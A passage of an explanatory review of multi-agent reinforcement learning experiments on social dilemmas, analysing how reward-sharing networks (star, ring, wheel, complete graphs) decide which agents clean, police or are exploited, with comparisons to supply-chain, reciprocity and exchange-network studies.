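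### Who did the cleaning?

In all five Cleanup runs on the star, the hub was the main cleaner and collected no apples. In the stable equilibrium of the public goods game with perfect substitutes, the hub instead free-rides, because it needs only enough effort nearby. In Cleanup, it also benefits when the leaves get apples, which it can provide by cleaning.

Once the hub has stopped picking apples, the leaves have even less reason to help, because the hub has no apples for them to care about and each leaf is effectively maximising its own reward again. The hub has no reason to change either. If it returned to the orchard, taking an apple from a leaf would leave its training reward unchanged, and the waste would build up again. If the four leaves share the apples equally, the hub's training reward is four times a leaf's.

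The same reasoning suggests how many agents will clean on each graph. Suppose one agent already cleans full time and the other four split the apples evenly. The table shows how many extra apples a second agent would need for each apple it gave up to clean.

| Graph, N = 5 | First cleaner | Possible second cleaner | Extra apples needed for each apple given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | hub | any leaf | no number is enough |
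| Ring | any agent | neighbour of the first | more than 2 |
| Ring | any agent | non-neighbour of the first | more than 0.5 |
| Wheel | hub | any rim agent | more than 0.5 |
| Complete | any agent | any other agent | any |

On the ring, a second cleaner is more likely to be an agent not linked to the first. Public goods theory also predicts two non-adjacent contributors on the ring, but for a different reason. In the star, the hub would have to clean alone. In the complete graph, too many agents may clean because none of them cares who picks the apples.

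Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) found this problem in the equivalent of a six-agent complete graph. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, they trained six PPO agents in Cleanup and gave each the average of all six rewards. (An average ranks outcomes in the same way as the sum that Gao and Ventresca use.) In the most common outcome, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, about 700 each. When the agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's average, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. The average reward over eight runs was 33% higher than with fully shared rewards. Radke and colleagues explain that full sharing left the extra cleaners with too little incentive to learn to pick apples. They also suspect that when more agents share a reward, each finds it harder to learn which of its own actions helped.

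The reported equality score is perfect for the fully shared group, but it was measured after sharing, which guarantees that result. If two of six agents pick all the apples in equal amounts, the equality score for apples picked is 0.33. With four equal pickers it is 0.67. So a complete graph can contain agents that do all the cleaning and collect no apples, as the star does, but in the complete graph any agent could end up in that role.

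Whether such a cleaner is exploited depends partly on how the reward is divided after the game. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents that kept a fraction of their own reward and divided the rest equally among the others. Before sharing began, three agents in a recorded run of Cleanup cleaned at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back when the apples ran out. After training with sharing, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others picked. If agents keep 25% of their reward and the other six pick equal amounts, a full-time cleaner ends up with 86% as much as each picker.

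Gao and Ventresca's hub receives nothing from the leaves, which keep all their apples, although those apples count in the hub's training reward. This fits the earlier definition of exploitation because the leaves gain from the hub's costly work and do none in return. The hub's training reward gives it no reason to want a larger share for itself, so the leaves aren't outwitting it.

### Does the hub use fines to protect its neighbours?

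A low reward in Harvest can come from fining others as well as from restraint, because imposing a fine also reduces an agent's own reward. Gao and Ventresca counted how often each agent used its fining beam, which they call aggressiveness. Hubs began as the least aggressive agents, then fired very often for a period before settling at a lower level. The table gives their average counts for each stage, the last of which covers the final 40% of training.

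| Position | After early exploration | Middle of training | Final stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub of the star | 1.2 | 503 | 18.5 |
| Leaves of the star | 6.7 to 40.6 | 83 to 147 | 13.3 to 24.5 |
| Hub of the wheel | 1.2 | 46 | 16.6 |
| Rim agents of the wheel | 2.3 to 3.6 | 21 to 30 | 2.8 to 13.5 |

The low starting level is unsurprising for an agent that loses 51 with each hit. Gao and Ventresca interpret the later firing as cooperation. In their view, a well-connected agent learns to punish agents that over-pick, giving up some of its own reward to keep the apples growing for those it cares about.

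In the star this happened in only two of the five runs. The averages above hide the difference:

| Star, final stage of Harvest | Hub's aggressiveness | Four leaves' aggressiveness, combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs in which the hub learned to punish | 37 | 54 |
| Three runs in which it didn't | 6 | 93 |

Gao and Ventresca report that in the other three runs, the leaves fired at one another indiscriminately to get at the apples. This is plausible because a leaf loses only 1 when it hits another leaf.

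Hughes and colleagues showed in Harvest that one agent policing the rest can be enough to preserve the apples, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. That agent's training reward fell whenever others earned more than it did, so it had a direct motive to fine richer agents. A star's hub has a direct motive not to fine anyone, because it cares about every agent it could fine. A fine raises the hub's training reward only if it saves the group more than 51 apples, which is more than an average agent without caring links earned in a whole episode.

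Single hits probably don't save that many apples often enough to explain the firing. Beams that miss are a more likely explanation, because they carry no penalty and could still drive an agent away from a sparse patch if it had learned to avoid them. Gao and Ventresca's measure counts shots, not hits, so it can't distinguish between costly punishment, harmless threats and purposeless firing. Five runs also don't show that the hub's policing calmed the leaves. The hub may instead have learned to police in the two runs where the leaves happened to be calmer.

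### Did caring raise the total reward?

With this kind of caring, the complete graph had the highest collective return in Harvest, about 138. How this compares with the 48.3 that each agent earned without caring links depends on whether 138 is a total or an average per agent. If it is a total, each agent earned about 28, little more than half of what the selfish agents earned, whereas an average of 138 would be almost three times the selfish agents' return.

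Gao and Ventresca use the "utilitarian metric", but it is unclear from the name whether their figures are sums or averages over agents. Hughes and colleagues describe the metric as the sum of all agents' rewards and, in the next sentence, as an average over agents. Their formula also divides by the length of the episode, which would make the numbers far smaller than any that Gao and Ventresca report.

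The reported return is more likely to be an average per agent than a total. Gao and Ventresca also trained 20 agents on a map enlarged to keep the resources per agent the same, and the return was between 55 and 62. If that were a total, each agent would have earned about 3, a sixteenth of what selfish agents earned in the group of five. As an average, it is slightly above the selfish level. If the returns are averages, the five agents in the complete graph earned about 690 in total, compared with about 240 without caring links.

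Such an increase would fit what Willis and colleagues found with seven agents. In Harvest, their group earned 208 on average when agents kept 46% of their own reward, and 540 when they kept 29%. These figures are totals, and the map and episode length differ from Gao and Ventresca's, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

Gao and Ventresca report that the star had the lowest collective return, which they attribute to three runs in which the hub failed to police the leaves. They must mean the lowest among the five-agent graphs, because a nine-agent graph on the same map had a lower return, about 27. The star also has the fewest caring links (four, compared with ten in the complete graph), so each leaf's training reward ignores three of the other four agents. The low return could come from these missing links as much as from the hub's failure to police. At least in Harvest, where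 a single greedy agent can strip a patch, having a hub that cares about everyone apparently works less well than having agents that care about one another.

More care isn't always better, though. Gao and Ventresca set α, the weight of each neighbour's reward relative to the agent's own, at 1. One can convert the settings of the other two experiments into the same weight:

| Experiment | Game and group | Setting with the highest reward | Equivalent α in a complete graph |
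| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willis and colleagues | Harvest, 7 agents | keep 29% | 0.4 |
| Willis and colleagues | Cleanup, 7 agents | keep 25% | 0.5 |
| Radke and colleagues | Cleanup, 6 agents | 0.2 own reward, 0.8 group average (among settings without teams) | 0.4 |

All three did best with agents that valued another agent's apple at about half of their own. Only Radke and colleagues found strong evidence that valuing it more does harm. In the experiments of Willis and colleagues, groups that shared somewhat more earned slightly less, but the differences could be due to chance. Their main finding is that when agents started out selfish and α was clearly below 0.4 in Harvest or 0.5 in Cleanup, the group's reward stayed significantly below its best level.

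### How much depends on the way care adds up?

In Gao and Ventresca's experiment, a hub cares about more agents than a leaf does. Its total concern for others is also four times as great, because every neighbour's reward counts in full. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Suppose instead that each agent added the average of its neighbours' rewards to its own. If an agent cleaned and the others shared the apples evenly, each neighbour would get a quarter of them, so the average would be the same whether the agent had one neighbour or four. Cleaning would then be worthwhile for the hub, as for every other agent, only if it produced more than three extra apples for each one given up, which is the leaf's threshold in the first table.

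Averaging neighbours' rewards would remove the hub's special burden, but it might also leave nobody willing to clean. In a complete graph of five, averaging is the same as setting α to 0.25, well below the 0.5 that Willis and colleagues found necessary in Cleanup, though they studied a group of seven. Gao and Ventresca's undivided care gets the cleaning done in the star by making one agent want to do all of it.

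Agents can also share rewards without creating any extra. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent divides its reward among itself and its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a leaf would keep half of its reward and give half to the hub, while the hub would keep a fifth and give a fifth to each leaf. The hub would still prefer a leaf to pick an apple, since it would get half of the leaf's apple and only a fifth of its own, so it would probably still clean. But if the leaves picked all the apples, the hub would receive half of the total and each leaf would keep an eighth, so the same graph and division of labour would make the hub the richest agent.

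The hub's low reward also depends on adding the agents' rewards together. Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022) introduced networks of this kind in *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tried a weighted sum but got much better results from a weighted product. In their task, which wasn't a social dilemma, three agents had to reach three landmarks, and one agent moved slowly. When all three cared about one another, one of the faster agents learned to push the slow one towards a landmark before going to its own.

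If agents trained on the product of their own and their neighbours' rewards, an agent couldn't make up for a neighbour's failure by doing well itself, because a product is close to zero if any one of the rewards is. In a star, a leaf's training reward would be its own reward times the hub's. If the hub cleaned all day and picked nothing, every leaf's training reward would be zero, however many apples it had. The leaves would then have a strong reason to clean for a while and let the hub pick. With Gao and Ventresca's sum, a leaf could make up for a hub with no reward by picking enough apples itself. A product works only with positive rewards, so one would have to change the fines, which can push an agent's reward below zero.

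The result for the star's hub is consistent, and more runs of the same experiment would probably not overturn it. It also has some support from larger graphs of seven and nine agents, where the agent with the most neighbours devoted more than 99% of its combined cleaning and picking actions to cleaning. The result for the wheel is less certain because the order of rewards varied across five runs. The most useful additional experiment would test a star and a wheel of 20 or more agents, with and without dividing care by the number of neighbours. Gao and Ventresca did vary which neighbours agents care about, and in the star this change alone made the hub the richest agent.

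## Is it the position in the graph or the direction of care that decides who is exploited?

When agents in a star care about all their neighbours, the hub cares about four agents and all four care about it. Its low reward could therefore come from its central position or from how many others it cares about. To help separate these explanations, Gao and Ventresca ran two further conditions that kept each graph the same and changed only whose rewards an agent adds to its own.

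In the triangle condition, agents care about a neighbour only if the two share a triangle. In the path condition, they care about a neighbour only if it is the agent with the highest betweenness or lies on a shortest path to that agent.

A star has no triangles, so in the triangle condition no agent cares about any other, and all five are ordinary selfish learners. In the path condition, each leaf cares about the hub, as before. The hub cares about nobody because it is the most central agent.

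### One hub, three outcomes

Converting the 95% confidence intervals for the bridging index into the hub's share of the reward gives:

| Condition | Does the hub care about the leaves? | Do the leaves care about the hub? | Hub's share, Harvest | Hub's share, Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All neighbours | Yes | Yes | 2–5% | 0% |
| Triangle | No | No | 19–21% | 9–41% |
| Path | No | Yes | 35–42% | 45–87% |

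The same hub on the same graph goes from poorest to richest. All the differences between conditions are statistically significant in both games.

With no caring links, the hub gets an equal share in Harvest, as expected from the symmetry argument. The interval for Cleanup also includes 20% but is much wider, probably because selfish agents earn only about 3 each there, so a few apples change the shares a lot.

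The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because they differ only in whether the hub cares about the leaves. In both, a leaf's training reward is its own game reward plus the hub's. Without the hub's concern for the leaves, its share in Harvest rises from about 3% to about 38%. The leaves' concern for the hub also matters when the hub is selfish, raising the hub's share from 20% to 38%, but it has little effect when the hub cares about the leaves.

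Gao and Ventresca didn't test the fourth combination, in which the hub cares about the leaves but they don't care about it. The hub would probably be as poor as in the first row, at least in Cleanup, where it collects no apples and the leaves therefore already have nothing to gain by caring about it.

The pattern also held on larger graphs of 7, 9 and 20 agents. In both games, the bridging index was lowest when agents cared about all their neighbours, higher in the triangle condition and highest in the path condition.

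### How the leaves end up working for the hub

In the path condition, a leaf gains nothing by taking an apple from the hub, because it counts the hub's apples as its own, but it gains 1 by taking an apple from another leaf. The hub gains 1 from any apple it takes, so it competes with every leaf, while the leaves compete only with one another. Fines also favour the hub, since a leaf still loses far more by hitting the hub than by hitting another leaf.

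In Cleanup, a hub that doesn't care about the leaves almost never cleans. Cleaning makes up less than 1% of its cleaning and picking actions, compared with 100% when it cares about the leaves. The leaves clean instead, and which leaves do it varies between runs. Their training reward hasn't changed, but the hub no longer cleans for them.

One can estimate how willing they are with the same rough calculation as before. Suppose that whoever is in the orchard shares the apples evenly, and a leaf considers leaving to clean:

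| Leaves already cleaning | Agents still picking | Extra apples the next leaf needs for each apple it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | more than 3 |
| 1 | 4 | more than 2 |
| 2 | 3 | more than 1 |
| 3 | 2 | any |

Each leaf that starts to clean makes it easier for the next one to join, because more of the remaining apples go to the hub, and every leaf counts the hub's apples toward its own reward. Later cleaners probably add fewer apples than the first, which works against this effect. If all pickers get equal amounts, a hub share of 45–87% means that, on average, at most about one leaf picks alongside the hub.

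The hub is now the exploiter, whereas the leaves exploit it when it cares about them.

### When different graphs give the same experiment

The graph affects only the reward formula, so position matters only through the reward by construction. Gao and Ventresca discovered how strongly care shifts rewards, and in which direction.

The design also means that two graphs are the same experiment whenever they give all the agents the same reward formulas:

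| Graph, N = 5 | Triangle condition | Path condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | nobody cares about anybody | no single most central agent |
| Star | nobody cares about anybody | leaves care about the hub |
| Wheel | same as caring about all neighbours | rim agents care about the hub |
| Complete | same as caring about all neighbours | no single most central agent |

The triangle condition adds nothing new on these four graphs. It either removes all care or leaves it unchanged, because every link in a wheel or a complete graph belongs to a triangle.

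In the path condition, the wheel is identical to the star because the rim links no longer affect anyone's reward, so the hub should do equally well on both. Late in training in Harvest, the hub fired an average of 1.6 times per episode on the wheel and 3.4 times on the star. If the program follows the published definitions, this difference is due to chance, and averages over five runs can vary by this much.

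In a complete graph, all agents tie for the highest betweenness. Suppose the program broke the tie by picking one of them. The other four would care about that agent and it would care about nobody, which is the same arrangement as in the star's path condition. It should become the richest agent even though its position in the graph is the same as everyone else's.

### Free-riding on an alliance

The triangle condition is more informative on the house graph. The three agents in the triangle at the top care about one another. The two at the bottom corners care about nobody, and nobody cares about them.

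In Cleanup, some of the three triangle members almost exclusively cleaned while the others almost exclusively picked apples, and which agent took which role varied between runs. In the outcome that Gao and Ventresca describe, two cleaned and one picked. The two outsiders picked apples throughout and never cleaned. If the three pickers got equal amounts, the triangle received a third of the apples despite having three of the five members and doing all the cleaning.

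The incentives fit this division. The first triangle member to clean needs more than 1 extra apple for each one it gives up, and the second needs more than 2. The third should never join them, because the outsiders would then get every apple.

The outsiders' success shows that an agent can gain without anyone caring about it if other agents care about someone who needs the same clean river. In the path condition on the star, the hub has this advantage, and the leaves also care about the hub itself.

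In Harvest, one triangle member typically fired about 20 times per episode late in training, the other two about 5 times each, and the outsiders about 20 times. Gao and Ventresca call the shots of the frequent shooter in the triangle altruistic punishment and the outsiders' shots selfish competition. These agents fired about equally often, so the distinction depends on whom they care about. But a triangle member loses only 1 by hitting an outsider, so the frequent shooter may be driving rivals away from its allies' apples, which would help the triangle but not necessarily the group.

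The house graph showed the same reversal as the star. When agents cared about all their neighbours, one of the two best-connected agents was always the main cleaner, but in the path condition the most central agents almost never cleaned.

The direction of care affects the group's reward as well. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the collective return in Harvest, which is probably an average per agent:

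| Condition | House, 5 agents | Larger graph, 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All neighbours | 104–120 | 55–62 |
| Triangle | 62–68 | 47–48 |
| Path | 76–86 | 64–73 |

On the house graph, the group did best in the condition that makes a well-connected agent the poorest. With 20 agents, the group did best in the path condition, which favours the most central agents. So a group doesn't always need its best-connected members to sacrifice themselves.

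Gao and Ventresca also let an automatic search adjust the weights of all three kinds of care during training, which raised the return on the house to about 151. When a neighbour qualifies for more than one kind of care, the weights are added together, so the improvement may come from more care as well as a better mixture.

### Does it matter who does the caring?

The agents in these experiments all have the same abilities. In their landmark task, where one of the three agents is slow, Haeri and colleagues compared six patterns of care, several of them one-way:

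| Whose success counts for each agent | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Only its own | The slow agent did much worse than the others, who sometimes pushed it away from a landmark |
| Everyone's | All three earned similar amounts, and the fast agents earned less than when selfish |
| Its own and, for the fast agents, the slow agent's | One or both fast agents helped the slow one before going to their own landmarks |
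| Only the slow agent's | The slow agent did well and the fast ones earned very little |
| Its own and the next agent's, in a one-way ring | All three earned similar amounts |
| Only the next agent's, in a one-way ring | The slow agent did well and the other two did badly |

The third pattern is a three-agent version of the star's path condition, with the slow agent as the hub. As in Gao and Ventresca's experiment, the agent at the centre benefited because the others cared about it and it didn't have to care about them. The slow agent was no faster here than in the selfish group, where it did worst.

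But care helps its recipient only if the carer is able to help, as the last pattern, a one-way ring, shows. Each agent in the ring cares about one other and receives care from one other, so the pattern of care favours nobody. The rewards were still unequal. A fast agent cared about the slow one and could push it to a landmark, while the slow agent could do little for the agent it cared about.

This is weaker evidence about exploitation than the evidence from the star. There was a landmark for every agent, so a fast agent could often help others and still earn its own reward, whereas an agent that cleans constantly in Cleanup earns no reward of its own.

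### What if a hub's links also bring it income?

One could object that Gao and Ventresca's star leaves out what real hubs often gain from their ties. A wholesaler that supplies 30 shops has duties to all of them, but it also earns money from all of them. In the star, the hub's links add obligations but don't give it any more apples to pick.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* includes a star in which the hub, called the tycoon, plays a prisoner's dilemma with every leaf and makes the same move against all of them. With the paper's basic payoffs, an agent that cooperates gives each neighbour 3, and one that defects gains 1 per neighbour. In a five-agent star, the hub earns 12 and each leaf earns 3 if all cooperate. If all defect, the hub earns 4 and each leaf earns 1.

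The question is again how much of its reward each agent can keep, and how much it must promise to others, if cooperating is to be the best choice whatever the others do. A leaf gains 1 by defecting, while the hub loses 3. If the leaf keeps a share s of its own reward, it must therefore receive at least s/3 of the hub's. The hub has to offer this to all four leaves, so

s + 4s/3 = 1,

which gives s = 3/7, or about 43%. With 31 leaves, the hub can keep only 9%. It is the limiting agent, because a leaf has no other neighbour whose reward could give it a reason to cooperate.

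The hub, in turn, needs only a seventh of each leaf's reward in the five-agent star. A leaf keeps three sevenths and gives one seventh to the hub, so three sevenths remain. The leaf can give this surplus to any other agent but can't keep it, because it would then gain by defecting. If the hub gets all of the surplus, the final rewards are 12 for the hub and 3 for each leaf, the same as if everyone had cooperated without any transfers. If the leaves divide the surplus among themselves, the hub gets about 6.9 and each leaf 4.3. In both cases, the hub has the most obligations but still earns the most, and everyone earns more than under universal defection.

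The same condition can be applied to the other graphs, with each agent playing all its neighbours:

| Graph | Most that every agent can keep, N = 5 | N = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 60% | 60% |
| Star | 43% | 9% |
| Wheel | 48% | 44% |
| Complete | 43% | 9% |

The links around a wheel's rim greatly reduce how much of its reward the hub must give away. In a wheel of 32 agents, a rim agent's incentive to cooperate can come mainly from its two rim neighbours, which each give it about 21% of their own reward, so the hub needs to give it only about 2%. Adding these 31 rim links to a star's 31 links therefore lets agents keep almost five times as much of their own reward. Adding all the remaining links as well undoes the gain, because each agent then affects 31 others.

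The paper also analyses a circle in which everyone plays everyone, with payoffs that halve with each step of distance. However large the circle is, agents can keep at least 43% and need to share only with their two nearest neighbours.

These results are calculations about rational players in a single round, and learning agents might not respond to the same transfers. The agents that Willis and colleagues trained shared equally with everyone, so those experiments didn't test whether a hub that makes transfers to its leaves still does better than they do.

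## Who gains when some agents need others in order to earn?

The tycoon in the previous section was a rational player who could promise transfers in advance. The learning agents in Bakker and colleagues' supply chain have no such promises or caring links, and they have to learn by trial and error that they need each other.

### How the agents learned to repair each other's centres

At the start of each 1,000-step episode, four agents from a population of eight take random places in the chain. In the basic layout, goods pass through the centres of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. (Bakker and colleagues call this layout circular because it bends round on the grid, but it has a beginning and an end, so it isn't a ring.)

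A centre has a 25% chance of breaking after each item, so it handles four items on average before it breaks. Without repairs, agent 1 would earn about 4 per episode. Agent 2 gets no more goods once either of the first two centres has broken, so it would earn about 2.3. Agents 3 and 4 would earn about 1.7 and 1.5. The agents need help to earn more than this.

Bakker and colleagues record help in a care matrix, which has an entry for each ordered pair of agents. The entry for agents 2 and 1, for example, is the number of times agent 2 helped to repair agent 1's centre, divided by the total number of breakdowns in the episode. In one typical run, help developed in four phases:

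| Phase | Ends after about | New behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 million steps | All agents process goods and occasionally try repairing centres earlier in the chain |
| 2 | 40 million steps | Agent 2 regularly repairs centre 1, and agents 3 and 4 do so less often |
| 3 | 120 million steps | Agent 1 repairs centre 2 in return, and agent 4 begins to repair centre 3 |
| 4 | no further change | Agent 3 repairs centre 4 in return |

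Agents first helped those earlier in the chain because that is where their own goods come from. One repair of centre 1 lets four more items through on average. Agent 1 gains nothing directly from repairing centre 2, which is probably why it learned to do so later. But if centre 2 is broken, agent 2 can't earn anything from the goods centre 1 sends on, so it has no reason to repair centre 1. Agent 1 therefore has to keep centre 2 working if it is to keep getting agent 2's help. The same thing then happened between agents 3 and 4, and an appreciable number of goods reached the end of the chain only in the last phase.

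The order of events varied between runs. In a second run, the last agent was the first to repair centre 1, and lasting mutual help emerged only in the final phase, which ended after about 350 million steps.

To test whether the help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues put a selfish agent in position 3 alongside three trained agents. The selfish agent had trained in a version where centres quickly repaired themselves, so it had never learned to help. It didn't repair agent 4's centre, and agent 4 stopped repairing the selfish agent's centre. Agent 4 may have been responding to its own broken centre rather than recognising a selfish neighbour.

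Two changes undermined this mutual help. When Bakker and colleagues let centres repair themselves after a while, agents returned help much less often, and the group's reward did not rise significantly. When each agent always had the same position, the agents didn't learn to help at all. An agent gets a small reward immediately for standing on its own tile, so leaving it is worthwhile only if someone is likely to help in return. Mutual help might therefore be harder to learn in a network where one agent is always the hub.

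Because the agents changed places, none held a rich position permanently. Over many episodes, each agent would on average spend equal time in every position.

### Who earns the most when the chain branches?

Bakker and colleagues also tested three branching layouts, with these average rewards over eight runs:

| Route of the goods | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total | Goods that reach the end |
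| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 2, and 1 → 3 → 4 | 126 | 4 | 56 | 49 | 234 | 26% |
| 1 → 2 → 3, and 2 → 4 | 136 | 117 | 10 | 8 | 269 | 8.5% |
| 1 → 2 → 4, and 1 → 3 → 4 | 119 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 198 | 8.4% |

Agent 1, on whom all the others depend, earned the most in all three, unlike the hub in a star of agents that care about all their neighbours. Its lead is partly built into the game, since every item another agent processes must first pass through centre 1, earning agent 1 a reward of 1. Agent 1 therefore can't earn less than anyone else, however little help it gets. How much it earned still depended on help, because at these rewards its centre would have broken about 30 times per episode.

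The other agents' rewards show more clearly who needs whom. In the first layout, agent 2 earned 4.01, almost exactly what an agent earns if nobody ever repairs its centre. No agent gets its goods from agent 2, so none has a strong reason to keep centre 2 working. Agent 1 could offer repairs in exchange for agent 2's help, but agent 1 needs only one helper at a time and has three candidates. Agents 3 and 4 earned far more because agent 4 gets its goods from agent 3, and agent 3 needs agent 4's help with repairs.

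In the second layout, agents 1 and 2 need each other in the same way and earned 136 and 117. Agents 3 and 4 are on separate branches, so neither has a reason to help the other, and they earned little more than they would have without any repairs.

Results were less predictable in the third layout, where agents 2 and 3 both depend on agent 1. Agent 1 exchanged help with both of them in only one of the eight runs. Agents 2 and 3 earned the same reward on average, but the rewards varied a lot between runs, depending on which pairs had formed.

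The group's total reward doesn't reliably measure how well the chain works. The second layout had the highest total, but fewer than one in ten items reached the end. Two agents near the source passed many goods to two agents who could hardly process any.

Goods flow only one way along each link in these layouts, so none of them is a star, a wheel or a complete graph in the sense used here. Ignoring the direction would be misleading. The second layout would become a star with agent 2 as its hub, but agent 2 earned less than agent 1, a leaf. The third would become a ring, in which all positions are alike, yet agent 1 earned seven times as much as agent 4. A star's hub can therefore expect the same advantage as agent 1 only if the leaves need it more than it needs any one of them.

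### When help can't go back to the giver

Each successful pair in the supply chain could exchange help directly. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studied a one-way ring, where no two agents can help each other directly. Agent A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A.

In their game, four agents each collect coins in their own room. Whenever an agent collects a coin, the agent whose colour matches the coin gains 2. The collector loses 1 if the coin is another agent's colour. In the one-way ring, A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, and so on. If every agent collects one coin, each gains 2 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1. But an agent earns more if it stops collecting while the others continue, because it still gains 2 and no longer loses 1.

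Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here because A judges B by what B has done for A, and B can't do anything for A. Le Gléau and colleagues use a graded version, in which an agent can help to any degree between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent's new degree of help is 60% of its old one plus 40% of a target slightly more generous than its partner's last move. The extra generosity shrinks if the partner gives less than it receives.

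In one setting, two agents that can help each other reach a degree of cooperation of 0.12 after one step and 0.47 after five, and it then approaches 1. If the partner can't return the help, the degree peaks at about 0.16 after two steps and falls towards 0. Every agent on the one-way ring is in this position, so all four stop cooperating even though none has done anything wrong.

In the graph-based version, A adjusts its help to B according to how much B helps anyone, not just A. It adjusts its total effort according to how much help it gets from anyone. It then treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of help that can pass through it. A standard algorithm finds the largest flow that can leave A and return, and A helps only along the routes of that flow. If one link in the ring has a capacity of 0.5 and the others have a capacity of 1, only 0.5 can return to A, so A helps B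 to a degree of 0.5.

If C stops helping D, B can see this and stops helping C. On a one-way ring, this also ends everyone else's cooperation, because there is no other cycle. Le Gléau and colleagues describe another layout in which each agent can also help the agent two places ahead. If D defects there, C can help A directly, so A, B and C can keep cooperating without D.

Le Gléau and colleagues compared four strategies over five runs of 500 steps. The table gives rewards per 100 steps. In the comparison game, the four agents form two separate pairs that can exchange help.

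| Strategy | Total reward, two pairs | Total reward, one-way ring | Gain from always helping instead of defecting, if the other three use this strategy (ring) | Gain from using this strategy instead of defecting, if the other three defect (ring) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish learning | 2.5 | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
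| Always help | 67.8 | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat works well in pairs but fails almost completely on the ring. The graph-based version does nearly as well there as agents that always help, and it also makes defecting unprofitable. It loses almost nothing among defectors, where an agent that always helps would lose heavily.

This protection depends on knowing who is helping whom. In a separate test, Le Gléau and colleagues compared agents that received this information with agents that had to infer it from one another's moves. When agents had to infer it, the total reward on the ring fell only from 64.9 to 57.9, but the gain of 14.5 from cooperating with such agents became a loss of 16.0. A graph-based agent among three defectors lost 14.1, so it was almost as easy to exploit as an agent that always helps.

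These agents learned only how to collect coins for themselves or for others, whereas the supply chain agents learned to return help. Le Gléau and colleagues programmed the rule for choosing whom to help. Each agent has a separate policy for each set of agents it might help, trained on a reward that includes those agents' rewards. The rule therefore switches caring links on and off during the game. The number of policies doubles with every additional agent, which would make 32 agents impractical.

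A star whose links all point towards the hub contains no cycle, so agents using graph-based tit-for-tat would not help each other. In Gao and Ventresca's path condition, by contrast, the leaves work for the hub because they care about it, without needing anything in return.

### When each agent can make only one deal

Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied a different kind of dependence, in which two agents earn something only if they agree on how to divide it. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews the laboratory experiments. In most of them, linked participants bargain over a fixed number of points, and each can make only one deal per round.

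Suppose every deal is worth 24 points, a common amount in these experiments. If the hub of a five-agent star makes a deal with one leaf, the other three leaves get nothing. Any leaf left out would gain by accepting a single point, so the hub can play the leaves off against each other until it gets nearly all 24.

Economists make this precise with the idea of a balanced outcome, which *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) traces back to Nash's bargaining theory. An outcome is stable if no two linked agents could both gain by leaving their current partners to deal with each other. A stable outcome is balanced if the two agents in every deal gain equally over their best alternatives. As *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) explains, an agent's best alternative is what it would keep after offering another neighbour as much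 as that neighbour gets now.

In the star, the hub's alternative is a leaf that is getting 0, so it is worth all 24 points. The hub must get 24 and its partner 0. Applying the same definition to all four graphs gives:

| Graph | Balanced outcome, N = 5 | Balanced outcome, N = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star | hub 24, leaves 0 | hub 24, leaves 0 |
| Ring | none | equal shares of 12, or alternating shares that add up to 24 |
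| Wheel | none | 12 each |
| Complete | none | 12 each |

With five agents, the ring, the wheel and the complete graph have no stable outcome, because each contains a closed loop through all five agents. In a stable outcome, every two neighbours on this loop would need at least 24 points between them. Otherwise they would gain by making a deal with each other. Adding up the five pairs counts each agent twice, so the group would need at least 60 points. But only two deals are possible per round, worth 48 points in total. At least one agent always misses out and can tempt another away from its partner. On the ring and in the complete graph, each agent earns 9.6 points per round on average if all are equally likely to miss out.

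With 32 agents, everyone can have a partner in the ring, wheel and complete graph, but not in the star. The hub of the wheel therefore has no advantage, although it has 31 possible partners. If it demanded 14 points, its partner would be left with 10 and could instead offer a rim neighbour 13, one more than the neighbour's current 12, and keep 11. A leaf in the star can't do this because it is connected only to the hub.

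The ring allows more inequality than the complete graph, even though both are symmetric. On a ring of 32 agents, every other agent could get 18 points while the rest get 6. An agent with 6 would like a better deal, but both its neighbours are getting 18. In a complete graph, two agents with 6 would be linked and could make a deal that gives them 12 each.

The limit of one deal per round gives the star's hub its bargaining power, but doesn't necessarily earn it more points. If the hub could make a deal with every leaf in every round, the leaves would no longer compete. With equal splits, the hub would get 12 points from each of the four leaves, or 48 in total, and each leaf would get 12. The limit raises the hub's share of the group's points from half to all, but cuts its points from 48 to 24.

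### Turning a complete graph into a star

An agent can have a hub's power even in a complete graph if its deals are worth more than other deals. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Cook and Emerson tested this idea in 1978 by giving all participants the same number of possible partners but, in some networks, making deals with a central participant worth more than deals among the others. The differences in earnings between the central participant and the rest persisted in those networks but became very small when all deals were worth the same.

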